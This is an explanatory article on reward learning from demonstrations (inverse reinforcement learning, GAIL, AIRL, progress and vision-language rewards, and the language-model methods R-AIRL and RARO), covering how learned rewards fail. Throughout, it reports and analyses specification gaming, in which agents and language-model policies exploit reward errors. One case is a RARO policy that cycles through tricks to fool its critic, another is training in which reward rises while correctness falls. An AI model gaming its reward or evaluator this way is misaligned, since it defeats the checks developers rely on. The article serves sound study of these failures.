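# Risks of Replacing the Environment Reward with a Reward Learned from Demonstrations

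## What changes when a learned reward replaces the environment reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. After the agent acts, it receives a number, called the reward, that rates the result, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect higher rewards. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but many practical tasks have no built-in score. Developers then fit a function to recordings of people (or other agents) doing the task and use the function's output as the reward. The agent learns to increase that output, which may not measure what the developers wanted.

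*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026) includes a task in which a real robot arm must put a lid on a pot. The arm starts with the lid in its gripper. The *state* at each time step is the positions of the arm, lid and pot. The agent observes part of the state through a camera image and a reading of the gripper's position, and it chooses an *action*, which here is a small shift of the gripper. The *policy*, usually written π(a|s), gives the probability of taking action a in state s. An attempt, or *episode*, lasts 30 steps, and the agent receives a reward only at the end, 1 for success or 0 for failure.

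Training searches for the policy with the highest expected *return*, the total reward over an episode:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) gives the rule of thumb that an agent looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, or roughly 100 steps when γ = 0.99. At that setting, a success on the last of the 30 steps is worth about 0.75 at the start of the episode. At γ = 0.9 it would be worth only about 0.05, so the opening moves would get very little credit for it. Discounting depends only on when a reward arrives, so the reward itself must distinguish covering the pot from any other way of moving the arm.

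### Why the environment reward is often missing

An environment reward is a reward supplied with the task itself, such as a game score or the output of a success sensor. A kitchen has neither, so for the pot, Gumbsch and colleagues wrote a test by hand that counts an episode as a success if the gripper comes within a few centimetres of a target position. The test does not check the lid, so an arm that dropped it halfway and carried on to the target would pass. This is probably good enough in a laboratory when the lid is firmly in the gripper. People typically write rewards this way, choosing a quantity that the equipment can measure and hoping that it tracks the goal.

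Sometimes the equipment cannot measure the reward automatically. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) describes a robot that places a mug on a plate in a set-up without automatic object tracking, so an operator had to label the reward by keyboard while the robot trained. In other tasks, a correct reward exists but is too rare to learn from. The dungeon game NetHack has a clear winning condition, but agents reach it so rarely that developers train them on the game's running score instead. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels killing monsters and did not try to progress through the dungeon.

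The remaining option is to write a better reward, which people mostly do by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on eight publications whose authors were willing to describe how they designed their rewards. All eight had adjusted weights or terms by hand until the car drove acceptably. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out the problem with this procedure: designers have particular training scenarios in mind, and a reward that works in those can produce unwanted behaviour in a new one.

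Even published benchmark rewards have such loopholes. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined the walking and crawling rewards in a widely used set of humanoid-robot tasks. Nine of the 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the available reward, but the only two raters, both co-authors, found all nine unnatural. Simple scripts written for the study, which hopped backwards or rocked in place, earned comparable amounts.

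The same study weakens the usual argument for demonstrations, which is that rewards are laborious to write. Language models now write reward code, and their rewards typically far outperform human-written ones. In one run, a model proposed eight rewards for a button-pressing task. The best produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded. Somebody or something still has to choose among the eight, and these systems choose by a benchmark score or by another model's judgment of the video. That score or judgment is itself a stand-in for the goal, so the problem of finding a good one remains.

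### Copying the demonstrator or learning a score

Demonstrating a task requires less of a person than writing a reward for it. An operator who steers the arm by remote control has to know how to cover a pot, but doesn't need a formula for what a covered pot is. A small number of recordings can be enough, such as 20 for the lid and 15 for the mug. However, *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) notes that developers often want machines to do things that people cannot demonstrate, for reasons of speed, scale or safety. People also mainly record successes. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) observes that large robot data sets contain little failed behaviour, which leaves a reward fitted to them with few examples of what to score low.

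Developers can use the recordings in two ways. The first, plain imitation, copies the actions. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, treats each recorded step as an example that pairs a state with the operator's action. It trains the policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible by maximising the sum of log π(a|s) over the data. This uses no reward. The known weakness is that errors compound. If the cloned policy moves the lid a centimetre too far to the left, the arm ends up in a position that no recording covers, so its next action is less reliable, and the one after that less reliable still.

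The alternative is to infer from the recordings a reward r̂ that measures how good a state or action is, and then to run reinforcement learning on r̂. The agent can try movements that nobody showed it, keep those that score well, and learn to recover from its mistakes. It can also outperform the demonstrator. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) ranked poor demonstrations of video games and simulated locomotion from worst to best, and fitted a reward that gave the higher-ranked ones a higher return. Agents trained on that reward often performed more than twice as well as the best demonstration.

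A learned reward makes it possible to surpass the demonstrator but does not guarantee it. Most methods of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour, look for a reward under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal. If the operator was slow and clumsy, slow and clumsy behaviour scores as nearly optimal under such a reward, and Brown and colleagues argue that the resulting agents perform at about the demonstrator's level, much as a cloned policy does. In their own experiments, the ranking supplied the missing information about which behaviour was better.

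Plain imitation cannot surpass the demonstrator by design, but it also gives the agent no learned score to exploit. A cloned policy may be incompetent, or may reproduce a bad habit, yet no part of its training pays it for discovering something the demonstrator never did. Reinforcement learning on r̂ pays for exactly that. The search that finds a faster way to cover the pot is the same search that finds a way to score well with the pot uncovered, and the agent has only r̂ to tell them apart. (Some methods that go by the name of imitation belong on this side of the line: adversarial imitation trains a classifier to separate the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and uses its output as a score.)

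### From the goal to the policy

The whole procedure is a chain:

intended goal → demonstrations → learned reward → trained policy

Rudner and Toner distinguish the *ideal specification*, what the designer wants, from the *design specification*, the objective built into the system, and the *revealed specification*, what the system does. Their example is a robot that should move a mug quickly without breaking anything. In reward learning, the ideal specification corresponds to the true reward, which would express the goal exactly, and the design specification to the learned reward. Demonstrations add a step between the two, because a fitting procedure produces the learned reward from recordings instead of a person writing it. Errors can enter before, during, and after the fitting.

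The typical fault between the goal and the demonstrations is ambiguity, meaning that the demonstrations fit more than one reward. In every successful recording of the pot task, the lid ends up on the pot, the gripper ends up above the pot, and the dark opening disappears from the camera image. A reward for any one of these outcomes would fit all 20 recordings. A reward of zero everywhere would also fit, because it makes all behaviour equally good and the demonstrations therefore optimal. More recordings of the same kind do not help, because the same three outcomes occur together in them too.

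To infer a demonstrator's goals from their actions, a method has to assume something about how the actions depend on the goals. If that assumption is false, the learned reward can be wrong. For example, if the demonstrator moved slowly because the remote control was awkward, a method that treats every movement as deliberate may conclude that slowness is part of the task.

The other is a spurious feature, something that correlates with success in the data but does not cause it. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues report what looks like a case of this on a real robot. They used Robometer, a vision-language reward model (a model that reads video and a written task and outputs a score), which its developers had trained on recordings from many robots, including failures. On a cup-stacking task, Robometer put progress at around one half before any cup had moved, because the scene already contained stacked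 cups. The robot's original policy stacked the cups in 9 of 20 trials. After reinforcement learning with this reward, it succeeded in 1 of 20, even though the reward also included a person's judgement of success. The drop is too large to put down to luck, even with only 20 trials.

The last step, training a policy on the learned reward, adds the risk that the policy will exploit the reward's errors. Gumbsch and colleagues demonstrate this in a simulated task where a robot must place a nut on a peg. They gave an off-the-shelf vision-language model a written description of the task and had it reward the agent at every step. Across five repetitions, the reward rose steadily during training, but the agent never completed the task. No demonstrations were used to produce this reward, so the experiment isolates the effect of optimising a policy against an inaccurate reward.

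The score was poor to begin with. The same researchers tested the model, with a generic instruction, on clips cut from three successful demonstrations. It rewarded 5.3% of the clips in which the nut was not yet in place, a false-positive rate that a developer might well accept, but only 0.6% of the clips in which the nut was in place. By this measure, an agent had, if anything, a reason to stop short of finishing.

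The replacement can still succeed. When Gumbsch and colleagues used demonstrations to revise the model's written instruction before training, the robot learned to put the lid on the pot about as well as it did with the hand-written test, and noticeably better than it did with the unrevised instruction. However, the researchers measured success by the gripper's position, while the revised instruction also requires the lid to rest on the pot after the gripper has let go. Both criteria only approximate a covered pot, and without the true reward there is no way to determine which is closer.

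### Misspecification and gaming

A reward is misspecified if the best policy under it performs worse, as measured by the true reward, than the best policy under the true reward. That is, J_R(π̂) < J_R(π*), where π̂ is the best policy under the learned reward and π* is the best policy under the true reward R. A learned reward can therefore differ from the true one in every value and still do no harm if it leads to equally good behaviour.

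Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is behaviour that scores well on the stated reward without achieving the intended goal. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, so it learned to flip the block upside down instead of stacking it.

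A misspecified reward can give high scores to behaviour that isn't good, and gaming is behaviour that earns those scores. A reward can be misspecified for a long time before any gaming occurs. A weak learning algorithm may never discover flipping the block, for example, in which case the reward is just as misspecified but nobody notices. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that correct specification can matter more as algorithms improve, since a very good optimiser may find an intricate way to exploit a slight error that a poorer one would miss.

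Dharna and colleagues also count it as reward hacking when the scoring rule is reasonable but the agent exploits a bug in the environment. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a simulated walker that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The definition above already covers such cases, because a reward that can be earned by sliding is misspecified in a simulator that permits sliding. Goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent that learned from a correct reward pursues something else in new situations, is a separate problem.

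Agents can exploit environment rewards too. In the best-known example, an agent trained on the score of the boat-racing game CoastRunners found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. It outscored human players by 20% on average without finishing the race. Using a learned reward instead changes where the errors lie and how easy they are to find. A careful reader can spot the flaw in the Lego reward because the formula includes only the bottom face. A learned reward is usually a neural network with no such formula to read, and its errors tend to occur where there was little training data. Demonstrations of success provide little data on most states off the path to success, and an agent that learns by trial and error spends much of its early training in those states.

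## Turning demonstrations into a reward

Successful recordings contain very few examples that deserve a low score, so any method that turns them into a useful reward must compare them with something that scores lower. It may use other routes the demonstrator could have taken, the agent's own attempts, or earlier frames of the same video. This choice largely determines what the reward measures, and an agent can exploit whatever the comparison leaves out.

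### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared each recorded path with all the other paths the demonstrator could have taken. They wanted to model how taxi drivers choose a route. In their method, the developer first lists *features*, quantities that a program can count along a path, such as miles of motorway or the number of left turns. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, so a path ζ with feature counts f(ζ) has the return θ·f(ζ), and the task is to find the weights θ. The method assumes that demonstrators choose paths with probability

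P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f(ζ)) over all possible paths. Two paths with equal returns are equally likely, and one extra unit of return makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. (This form is exact only where actions have predictable results. Elsewhere it is an approximation.)

The exponential comes from how Ziebart and colleagues choose among the many probability distributions over paths that have the same average features as the demonstrations. They take the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as those averages allow and so adds no preference beyond what is needed to match them.

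Fitting means choosing θ to make the recorded paths as probable as possible. The gradient of their log-probability is simple:

(average features in the demonstrations) − (average features that the current θ predicts)

Suppose drivers can reach an airport by two routes, one with 10 miles of motorway and one with none, and 80% take the motorway. Motorway miles are the only feature, and the demonstrations average 8 of them. When the weight θ is 0, the model predicts an even split, which averages 5 miles, so the gradient is +3 and the weight rises. It settles at about 0.14 per mile, where the motorway route's return is 1.39 higher than the other's and the model predicts the observed four-to-one split. The learned weight therefore reflects how often drivers chose the motorway, given the alternatives in the model.

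*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that if the true reward is a weighted sum of the matched features, two policies with equal feature averages earn equal expected return, whatever the true weights are. An agent that matches the demonstrator's averages can therefore perform as well as the demonstrator even if the developer has recovered the wrong weights.

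Ziebart and colleagues modeled the taxi drivers' routes using GPS records from 25 drivers in Pittsburgh and 22 features covering road types, speeds, lanes and kinds of turn. On 7,403 held-out trips, the model's most probable route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took. For a model that always predicted the fastest route, the overlap was 72%.

The guarantee fails if the true reward depends on something outside the feature list. None of the 22 features measures ice on the road, so a route planner that maximised the fitted reward would choose routes without regard to ice. Ho and Ermon (2016) point out more generally, in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, that an agent can do better than the demonstrator on every reward the features can express and still not behave like the demonstrator. In the pot task from the previous section, a feature list that included the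 gripper's position but not the lid's would have this problem.

The guarantee covers an agent that reproduces the model's probabilities, including the 20% of trips that avoid the motorway. It doesn't cover an agent that maximises return, which would always take the motorway. If it could, it would drive up and down the motorway all day, since every mile earns 0.14. The fit didn't rule this out because it compared only two routes. Ziebart and colleagues treated driving as a cost, which removes the incentive to loop. To speed up computation, they compared recorded trips only with a limited class of reasonably good routes. Their fitted costs are therefore evidence about sensible routes but provide little evidence about strange ones, which a learning agent will also try.

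*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an extension that replaces the weighted sum with a neural network and trains it on the same difference between demonstrated and predicted behaviour. Developers no longer need to think of the right features in advance, but they lose a short list of features that they could check for omissions.

### Rewarding resemblance to the demonstrator

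Summing over all possible paths is feasible on a road map but not for a robot arm with continuous movements. Adversarial methods use the agent's own attempts as the comparison instead. Ho and Ermon introduced the best-known one, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record what the agent does.
2. Train a classifier, the *discriminator*, to output D(s, a), the probability that a given step came from the demonstrator and not from the agent.
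3. Update the policy by reinforcement learning, with a reward that increases with D.

(In Ho and Ermon's own notation, D is the probability that the step came from the agent, so D and 1 − D swap places.)

A common choice of reward is

r̂ = log D − log(1 − D)

which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use in their method, AIRL. A step with D = 0.9 earns about 2.2, a step with D = 0.5 earns nothing, and a step with D = 0.1 costs 2.2. If the discriminator is as good as it can be, r̂ equals log(ρ_E/ρ_π), where ρ_E and ρ_π are the frequencies with which the demonstrator and the agent take action a in state s. In other words, the reward measures whether the demonstrator did this more often than the agent currently does, and whether the pot ends up covered does not enter into it. A faster way of covering the pot that appears in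 no recording would score very badly, so these methods give up most of the hope of outperforming the demonstrator.

Resemblance to the demonstrations can still be a good substitute for the goal. Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using demonstrations from agents trained on the true reward. On the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance. On the hardest, a walking humanoid, it matched the demonstrator at every amount of data they tried, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60%. Cloning needed less data on one simple reaching task, however. The conditions were favourable to GAIL because the demonstrators were good and the discriminator received the physical state of the simulated body.

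On a real robot, the discriminator may use any difference between the recordings and the agent's attempts. If the operator's hand shook, shaking makes a step look more like a demonstration. If the operator recorded in the morning and the agent trains in the evening, the discriminator may distinguish recordings from attempts by image brightness alone and score every attempt low, whatever the arm does. Removing information from the discriminator's input can also hide failures. A discriminator that receives only gripper positions cannot penalise an arm for dropping the lid on the way.

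When episodes vary in length, the reward formula itself can encourage the agent to prolong them or end them early. GAIL's original reward is equivalent to −log(1 − D), which is positive at every step, so an agent may earn more by prolonging the episode. The alternative, log D, is always negative, so it favours ending early. The version with both terms can take either sign, but early in training D is low for nearly everything the agent does, so this version can also favour ending early. The pot task avoids this problem only because every episode lasts 30 steps.

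If GAIL training succeeds completely, the discriminator can no longer tell the agent from the demonstrator, so it outputs 0.5 everywhere. Fu and colleagues point out that the discriminator is then useless as a reward for training another agent. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) likewise notes that GAIL's rewards may not correspond to any true reward, even though they serve to match the demonstrator's behaviour.

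AIRL addresses this by building the policy's own action probabilities into the discriminator:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

Substituting this into the formula for r̂ gives f − log π(a|s). The learned part, f, still contains information after D has reached 0.5. But if f can be any function of state and action, it converges to the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities. An agent trained on it earns reward for doing what the demonstrator would have done in the original environment, even when the environment changes and that action no longer works. Fu and colleagues observed this in several experiments.

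They fix this by writing f as g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), where g depends only on the state. The h terms absorb potential shaping, a kind of addition to the reward that leaves the best policy unchanged. If the environment is deterministic, the true reward also depends only on the state, and the demonstrator is optimal in the maximum-entropy sense, then g recovers the true reward up to a constant. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attaches the same state-only condition to the result. A reward for the lid being on the pot meets this condition, but a reward that also requires the arm never to have pushed hard meets it only if the state includes a record of the force.

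### Time as a measure of progress

Ordinary video of someone doing a task doesn't record their actions, but its frames are in order. Progress rewards use the earlier frames as the low-scoring examples. In the simplest version, the developer labels frame t of a T-frame video as t/T and trains a network V to predict the label from the image. If training minimises squared error, the best prediction for an image is the average label of all the frames that look like it. V therefore measures how late such an image tends to appear in a successful recording.

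The agent's incentive depends on how the developer turns V into a reward. If the agent receives V at every step and the episode ends on success, waiting for 20 steps at V = 0.9 yields 18, while finishing immediately yields 1. Rewarding the increase, V(o′) − V(o), removes the incentive to wait. Without discounting, the increases over an episode add up to V(last image) − V(first image), so waiting or going back and forth adds nothing. The agent can then increase its total reward only by making the last image look more like the end of a recording.

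An image can look as if it comes from late in a recording for reasons other than a covered pot. By the end of each recording, the gripper is above the pot, and the operator's sleeve may have left the picture. An arm that drops the lid and moves to the usual final position shows some of these signs, and how much reward it gets depends on which of them the network uses. Every training video shows a successful attempt, so the network has no examples of an arm that keeps moving without making progress.

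Using time as the label also gives slow steps more reward than quick ones, regardless of their importance. If carrying the lid takes 24 of the 30 frames and lowering it takes 6, then carrying is worth 0.8 and lowering 0.2. An agent that stops with the lid hovering over the pot already has most of the reward. If lowering the lid sometimes knocks the pot over, stopping may have a higher expected return than finishing. An operator who hesitates also changes the values of the steps. Repetitive tasks such as stirring are even harder to label by time, because the same image occurs at every stage and so its average label is close to one half.

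### Adapting a vision-language model

A vision-language reward model bases its comparisons on the demonstrations and on its pre-training on images and descriptions of many other situations. A developer can use a handful of demonstrations to adapt the model by placing example images in the prompt, training the weights a little further, or revising the written instruction, as Gumbsch and colleagues did for the lid.

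The score measures how well the model matches the image to the words, so camera angles and hidden objects can affect it. From directly above, a lid resting on the pot may look almost the same as one the gripper is holding a centimetre higher. The model could also score a failed attempt as a success if the arm blocks the camera's view of the opening. A few recordings of success may not correct errors the model already makes, such as Robometer's errors on the cup-stacking task.

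Successful demonstrations can supply some low-scoring examples if the developer cuts them into clips and treats the early ones as unfinished. But these early clips show the task unfinished, not done wrongly. A model adapted on the clips gets examples of the lid in the air and on the pot, but none of the lid on the floor, so it must rely on pre-training for that case. This may be good enough for a lid, which is a common object with an obvious place. It seems less safe for the nut and peg, on which Gumbsch and colleagues' unadapted model failed.

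### Language models trained on expert answers

Developers face similar choices when they train language models on worked solutions. The demonstration is then a text, usually an answer with the reasoning that led to it, and behavioural cloning is called *supervised fine-tuning*. If a program can check the answer, the result can serve as the environment reward. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) introduces R-AIRL, which adapts AIRL to text and is meant to work without a checker.

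Applying AIRL directly would mean labelling all expert text as positive and all of the model's text as negative. The discriminator could then succeed by recognising the expert's style, and the language model would earn reward for sounding like an expert. R-AIRL prevents this by changing the labels. The positives are the expert's solutions and any of the model's solutions that reach the same final answer as the expert. The negatives are the model's solutions that reach a different answer and expert solutions with errors inserted by the researchers. For arithmetic, a program flips a plus or minus sign, alters a number, or swaps the final answer with an intermediate result. Both classes contain both styles, so the discriminator can't separate them by style alone. The reward for each token (a word or part of a word) is again log D − log(1 − D).

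In an experiment with a small model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, relabelling with the answer-agreement rule raised the share of held-out problems solved from 31% to 56%. It also raised the reward's correlation with correctness from 0.18 to 0.47. Including the inserted errors raised that correlation further, to 0.54, and reduced the reward's correlation with formatting to 0.11.

Fanconi and colleagues then compared R-AIRL with supervised fine-tuning for three models on three sets of questions: GSM8K, the multi-subject test MMLU-Pro, and the medical set MedReason. They tried a sparse reward that scores only the last token of a solution, an interval reward that scores every fifteenth token, and a dense reward that scores every token. The table gives the percentage of held-out questions each model answered correctly in a single attempt.

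| Questions | Model | Fine-tuning | Sparse | Interval | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 |
| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 55.1 |
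| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 67.6 |
| MedReason | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 76.7 |
| MedReason | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.3 |

The best version beats fine-tuning in seven of the nine pairs. The sparse version alone also wins seven, so the count isn't inflated by picking the best of three versions after the fact. Only the GSM8K gains are large. In the other four wins, the 95% confidence intervals overlap.

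The comparison also tests more than learning from demonstrations. On GSM8K, the expert's final answer is correct, so checking whether the model agrees with the expert amounts to marking its answer right or wrong. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't mark the model's own attempts. Part of R-AIRL's advantage probably comes from this marking, which would be hard to reproduce for an essay or a treatment plan, where two good answers rarely match word for word.

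The contrast in the table is sharpest for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, which scored 85.8% with the sparse reward but only 38.4% with the dense one, far below fine-tuning. This is probably because the dense version gives every token the label of the whole solution. Correct steps then count as negative if the solution later goes wrong, and faulty steps count as positive if it still reaches the right answer. Fanconi and colleagues attribute the dense reward's instability to token-level training amplifying the discriminator's mistakes. The problem isn't universal, since Qwen3-4B did nearly as well with the dense reward as with the sparse one.

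Yet the dense reward had some use even where it failed. When the researchers sampled 16 solutions per problem from the same badly trained Qwen2.5-7B and kept the one with the highest reward, accuracy rose from 38% to 56%. A reward can be good enough to choose among a model's existing answers and still be a bad target for training, because training moves the model towards answers that the reward scores incorrectly.

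This failure is hard to detect from the learned reward and the discriminator's accuracy alone. Fanconi and colleagues plot both alongside accuracy on held-out questions for Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro. In adversarial training, a discriminator accuracy near 50% normally suggests that the model's output has become as good as the expert's, but it also occurs when the model has learned to fool the discriminator. Only the held-out accuracy distinguishes the two cases. The researchers call a rising reward without a lasting rise in correct answers "reward–task decoupling", and they found it more often with denser rewards. They also used correctness on a validation set to decide which saved version of each model to keep. A developer with no way to check answers could neither detect decoupling from held-out accuracy nor choose a saved version by its correctness.

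### A critic that trains alongside the policy

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) returns to labeling answers by who wrote them, which R-AIRL was designed to avoid. In its method, RARO, one language model plays two roles. As the policy, it reasons about a question and answers it. As the critic, it receives the question with the expert's answer and the policy's answer, reasons about them, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The policy gets a reward of 1 if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie. On the mathematical tasks, the critic gets 1 for picking the expert's answer and 0.55 for a tie, so picking an answer has a higher expected reward than declaring a tie only when the pick is more than 55% likely to be right.

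The reward therefore measures whether the critic can tell the policy's answer from an expert's answer to the same question. How well this measures quality depends on the task. In the DeepMath experiments, Cai and colleagues discarded the data set's reasoning and kept only the final answers, which leaves little style to imitate. A policy answer such as "y = x" differs from the expert's mainly by being wrong, so resembling the expert is close to being correct. The largest policy, with 7 billion parameters, solved 57.5% of the problems, compared with 49.3% for the best alternative without an answer checker and 66.2% for ordinary reinforcement learning with one. On a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to 24, RARO solved 54.4%, nearly matching the 57.7% for training with a checker.

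In poetry, a much wider range of answers can resemble an expert's. RARO's poems beat the human originals in 25% of comparisons, up from 5.9% with supervised fine-tuning, but the judge was another language model, GPT-5. The rewards oscillated during training, and Cai and colleagues observe that the critic may give high scores to very different answers at different points. This makes it difficult to say what the poetry reward measures, beyond whatever the critic was scoring highly at the time.

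Their experiments also show the policy exploiting the critic. In an early form of the method, the policy cycled through a fixed set of tricks, returning to an old one once the critic no longer detected it. To prevent this, Cai and colleagues added a replay buffer, which stores past answers and supplies half of the critic's training examples. When they removed the buffer from the final method, the critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually output ties by default. Accuracy for the smallest policy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as with fine-tuning.

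R-AIRL is designed to block the style loophole in advance by changing what counts as a positive example. RARO lets the policy find loopholes and then trains the critic on them. This doesn't require matching final answers, so RARO can also be used for poetry. But it can only correct a loophole if exploiting it makes the policy's answer distinguishable from the expert's. The two methods have not been compared on the same models and questions, so the accuracies above don't show which is better.

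### Choosing a method

More demonstrations reduce the error in a learned reward, but they cannot supply a feature the reward lacks. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for rewards built from a fixed list of features, the error falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Doubling the demonstrations halves the error, whereas earlier guarantees required four times as many. The result holds even if no reward built from those features explains the demonstrator, but the error is then measured against the best of those rewards.

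The same researchers prove that behavioural cloning is equivalent to inverse reinforcement learning with a particular class of rewards, in which the reward for an action is proportional to the logarithm of its probability under a candidate policy. Similarly, AIRL without restrictions learned a reward that amounted to an instruction to copy. A learned reward can add something to imitation only through restrictions that a developer places on it, such as a feature list or dependence on the state alone, or through outside knowledge, such as a pre-trained model's idea of a covered pot. A developer's mistakes about the goal can also enter through these restrictions and this knowledge.

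With 20 recordings and a real robot, a short feature list or a pre-trained vision-language model is probably the practical choice. Adversarial methods need few demonstrations but a lot of practice. Ho and Ermon report that GAIL, one such method, needed about as many interactions with the environment as it took to train the demonstrators from the true reward. That much practice is tolerable in a simulator but may not be on a robot arm that takes a minute per attempt.

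If the reward has to work on a different robot or in another kitchen, a GAIL discriminator is a poor choice, and so is a critic that has to compare each new answer with an expert's. A state-only AIRL reward is a better choice when its assumptions hold. Fu and colleagues found that such rewards still produced good behaviour after large changes to the environment, while AIRL and GAIL performed about equally when the environment stayed the same. Progress networks and vision-language models are easy to reuse because they need only images, but a new camera position or a different pot may make their scores meaningless.

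The developer must still decide whether to keep updating the reward while the agent trains. A discriminator that keeps learning can lower the score of a trick soon after the agent finds it, if the trick looks different from the demonstrations. However, a reward of 2 early in training and a reward of 2 later come from comparisons with different agents, so a rising reward curve is weak evidence of improvement. A frozen reward is easier to test because the agent trains on the same function that the developer examined beforehand, but any loophole the developer missed stays open for the whole run.

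## What demonstrations leave undecided about the goal

A developer with unlimited recordings of a perfect demonstrator would still not know the demonstrator's reward, because different rewards can produce the same behaviour. *Identifiability* is the extent to which unlimited data would determine the right reward. Demonstrations usually determine the reward only in part.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described the full set of rewards under which an observed policy is optimal. This set always includes the reward of zero everywhere, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out. Ng and Russell excluded the zero reward with a heuristic that picks, from the rewards that fit, one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. But the preference for a wide margin comes from the method, and the operator may have thought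 several other ways of covering the pot were nearly as good.

### Rescaling and potential shaping

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which policy is best. If all rewards double, all returns double too, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Potential shaping is a less obvious change with the same property. It takes any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and replaces the reward R with

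R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the state that follows s. Suppose Φ is 5 when the lid is above the pot and 0 otherwise, and γ = 1. The agent gains 5 for moving the lid above the pot and loses 5 for moving it away again, so it cannot profit from going back and forth.

The additions cancel over an episode. Step t adds γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) − γᵗΦ(sₜ) to the return, and the next step subtracts the same γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) again. After n steps, only the two ends remain:

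γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The starting state s₀ doesn't depend on what the agent does. The other term is zero if Φ is zero wherever an episode can end, and it approaches zero if the episode never ends and γ is below 1. In both cases, shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

The condition on the final state matters for the progress reward from the previous section, V(o′) − V(o), which is potential shaping with γ = 1 added to a reward of zero. If V were zero at the end of every episode, all attempts from the same start would earn the same total reward and the agent would learn nothing.

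*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that rescaling and potential shaping are the only reward changes that preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the environment. In a single known environment, many more changes preserve it, such as lowering the reward for an action that is already a bad choice.

### When the ambiguity does harm

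Ambiguity about the reward is harmless if every reward that fits the demonstrations leads to equally good behaviour in the environment where the agent will work. The same ambiguity can cause a failure if that environment changes, as a small example shows.

In state s, an agent can go left to a goal, which has a true reward of 1, or right into a pit, which has a true reward of 0. Either way, the episode ends. The demonstrator always goes left. Now apply potential shaping with Φ(s) = 1 and Φ = 0 at the goal and in the pit:

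- left: 1 + γ·0 − 1 = 0
- right: 0 + γ·0 − 1 = −1

A method that scores actions could return this reward, and an agent trained on it would go left and reach the goal. In this environment, the learned reward is as good as the true one, so it isn't misspecified.

Then someone swaps what the two actions do. The learned reward still gives 0 for left and −1 for right, so the agent goes left, falls into the pit and earns a true reward of 0 when it could have earned 1. The learned reward is now misspecified although its values haven't changed, so misspecification depends on the environment as well as the reward. The agent also gets the highest learned reward it can without achieving the goal, which meets the definition of specification gaming even though it found no trick.

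The agent failed because the method credited the action with the value of the outcome. If the method had attached the same numbers to the outcomes, 0 for the goal and −1 for the pit, the agent would have gone right after the swap, so subtracting 1 from both actions did not cause this failure by itself. The demonstrations could not prevent it because going left and reaching the goal always occurred together. In longer tasks, shaping can move a reward in the same way, since a high potential at the goal lowers the reward for being there and raises the reward for the step before.

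The action-dependent rewards that Fu and colleagues tested failed in this way, for instance in a maze after the researchers moved the walls. On a real robot, a heavier lid or a different gripper also changes the result of an action.

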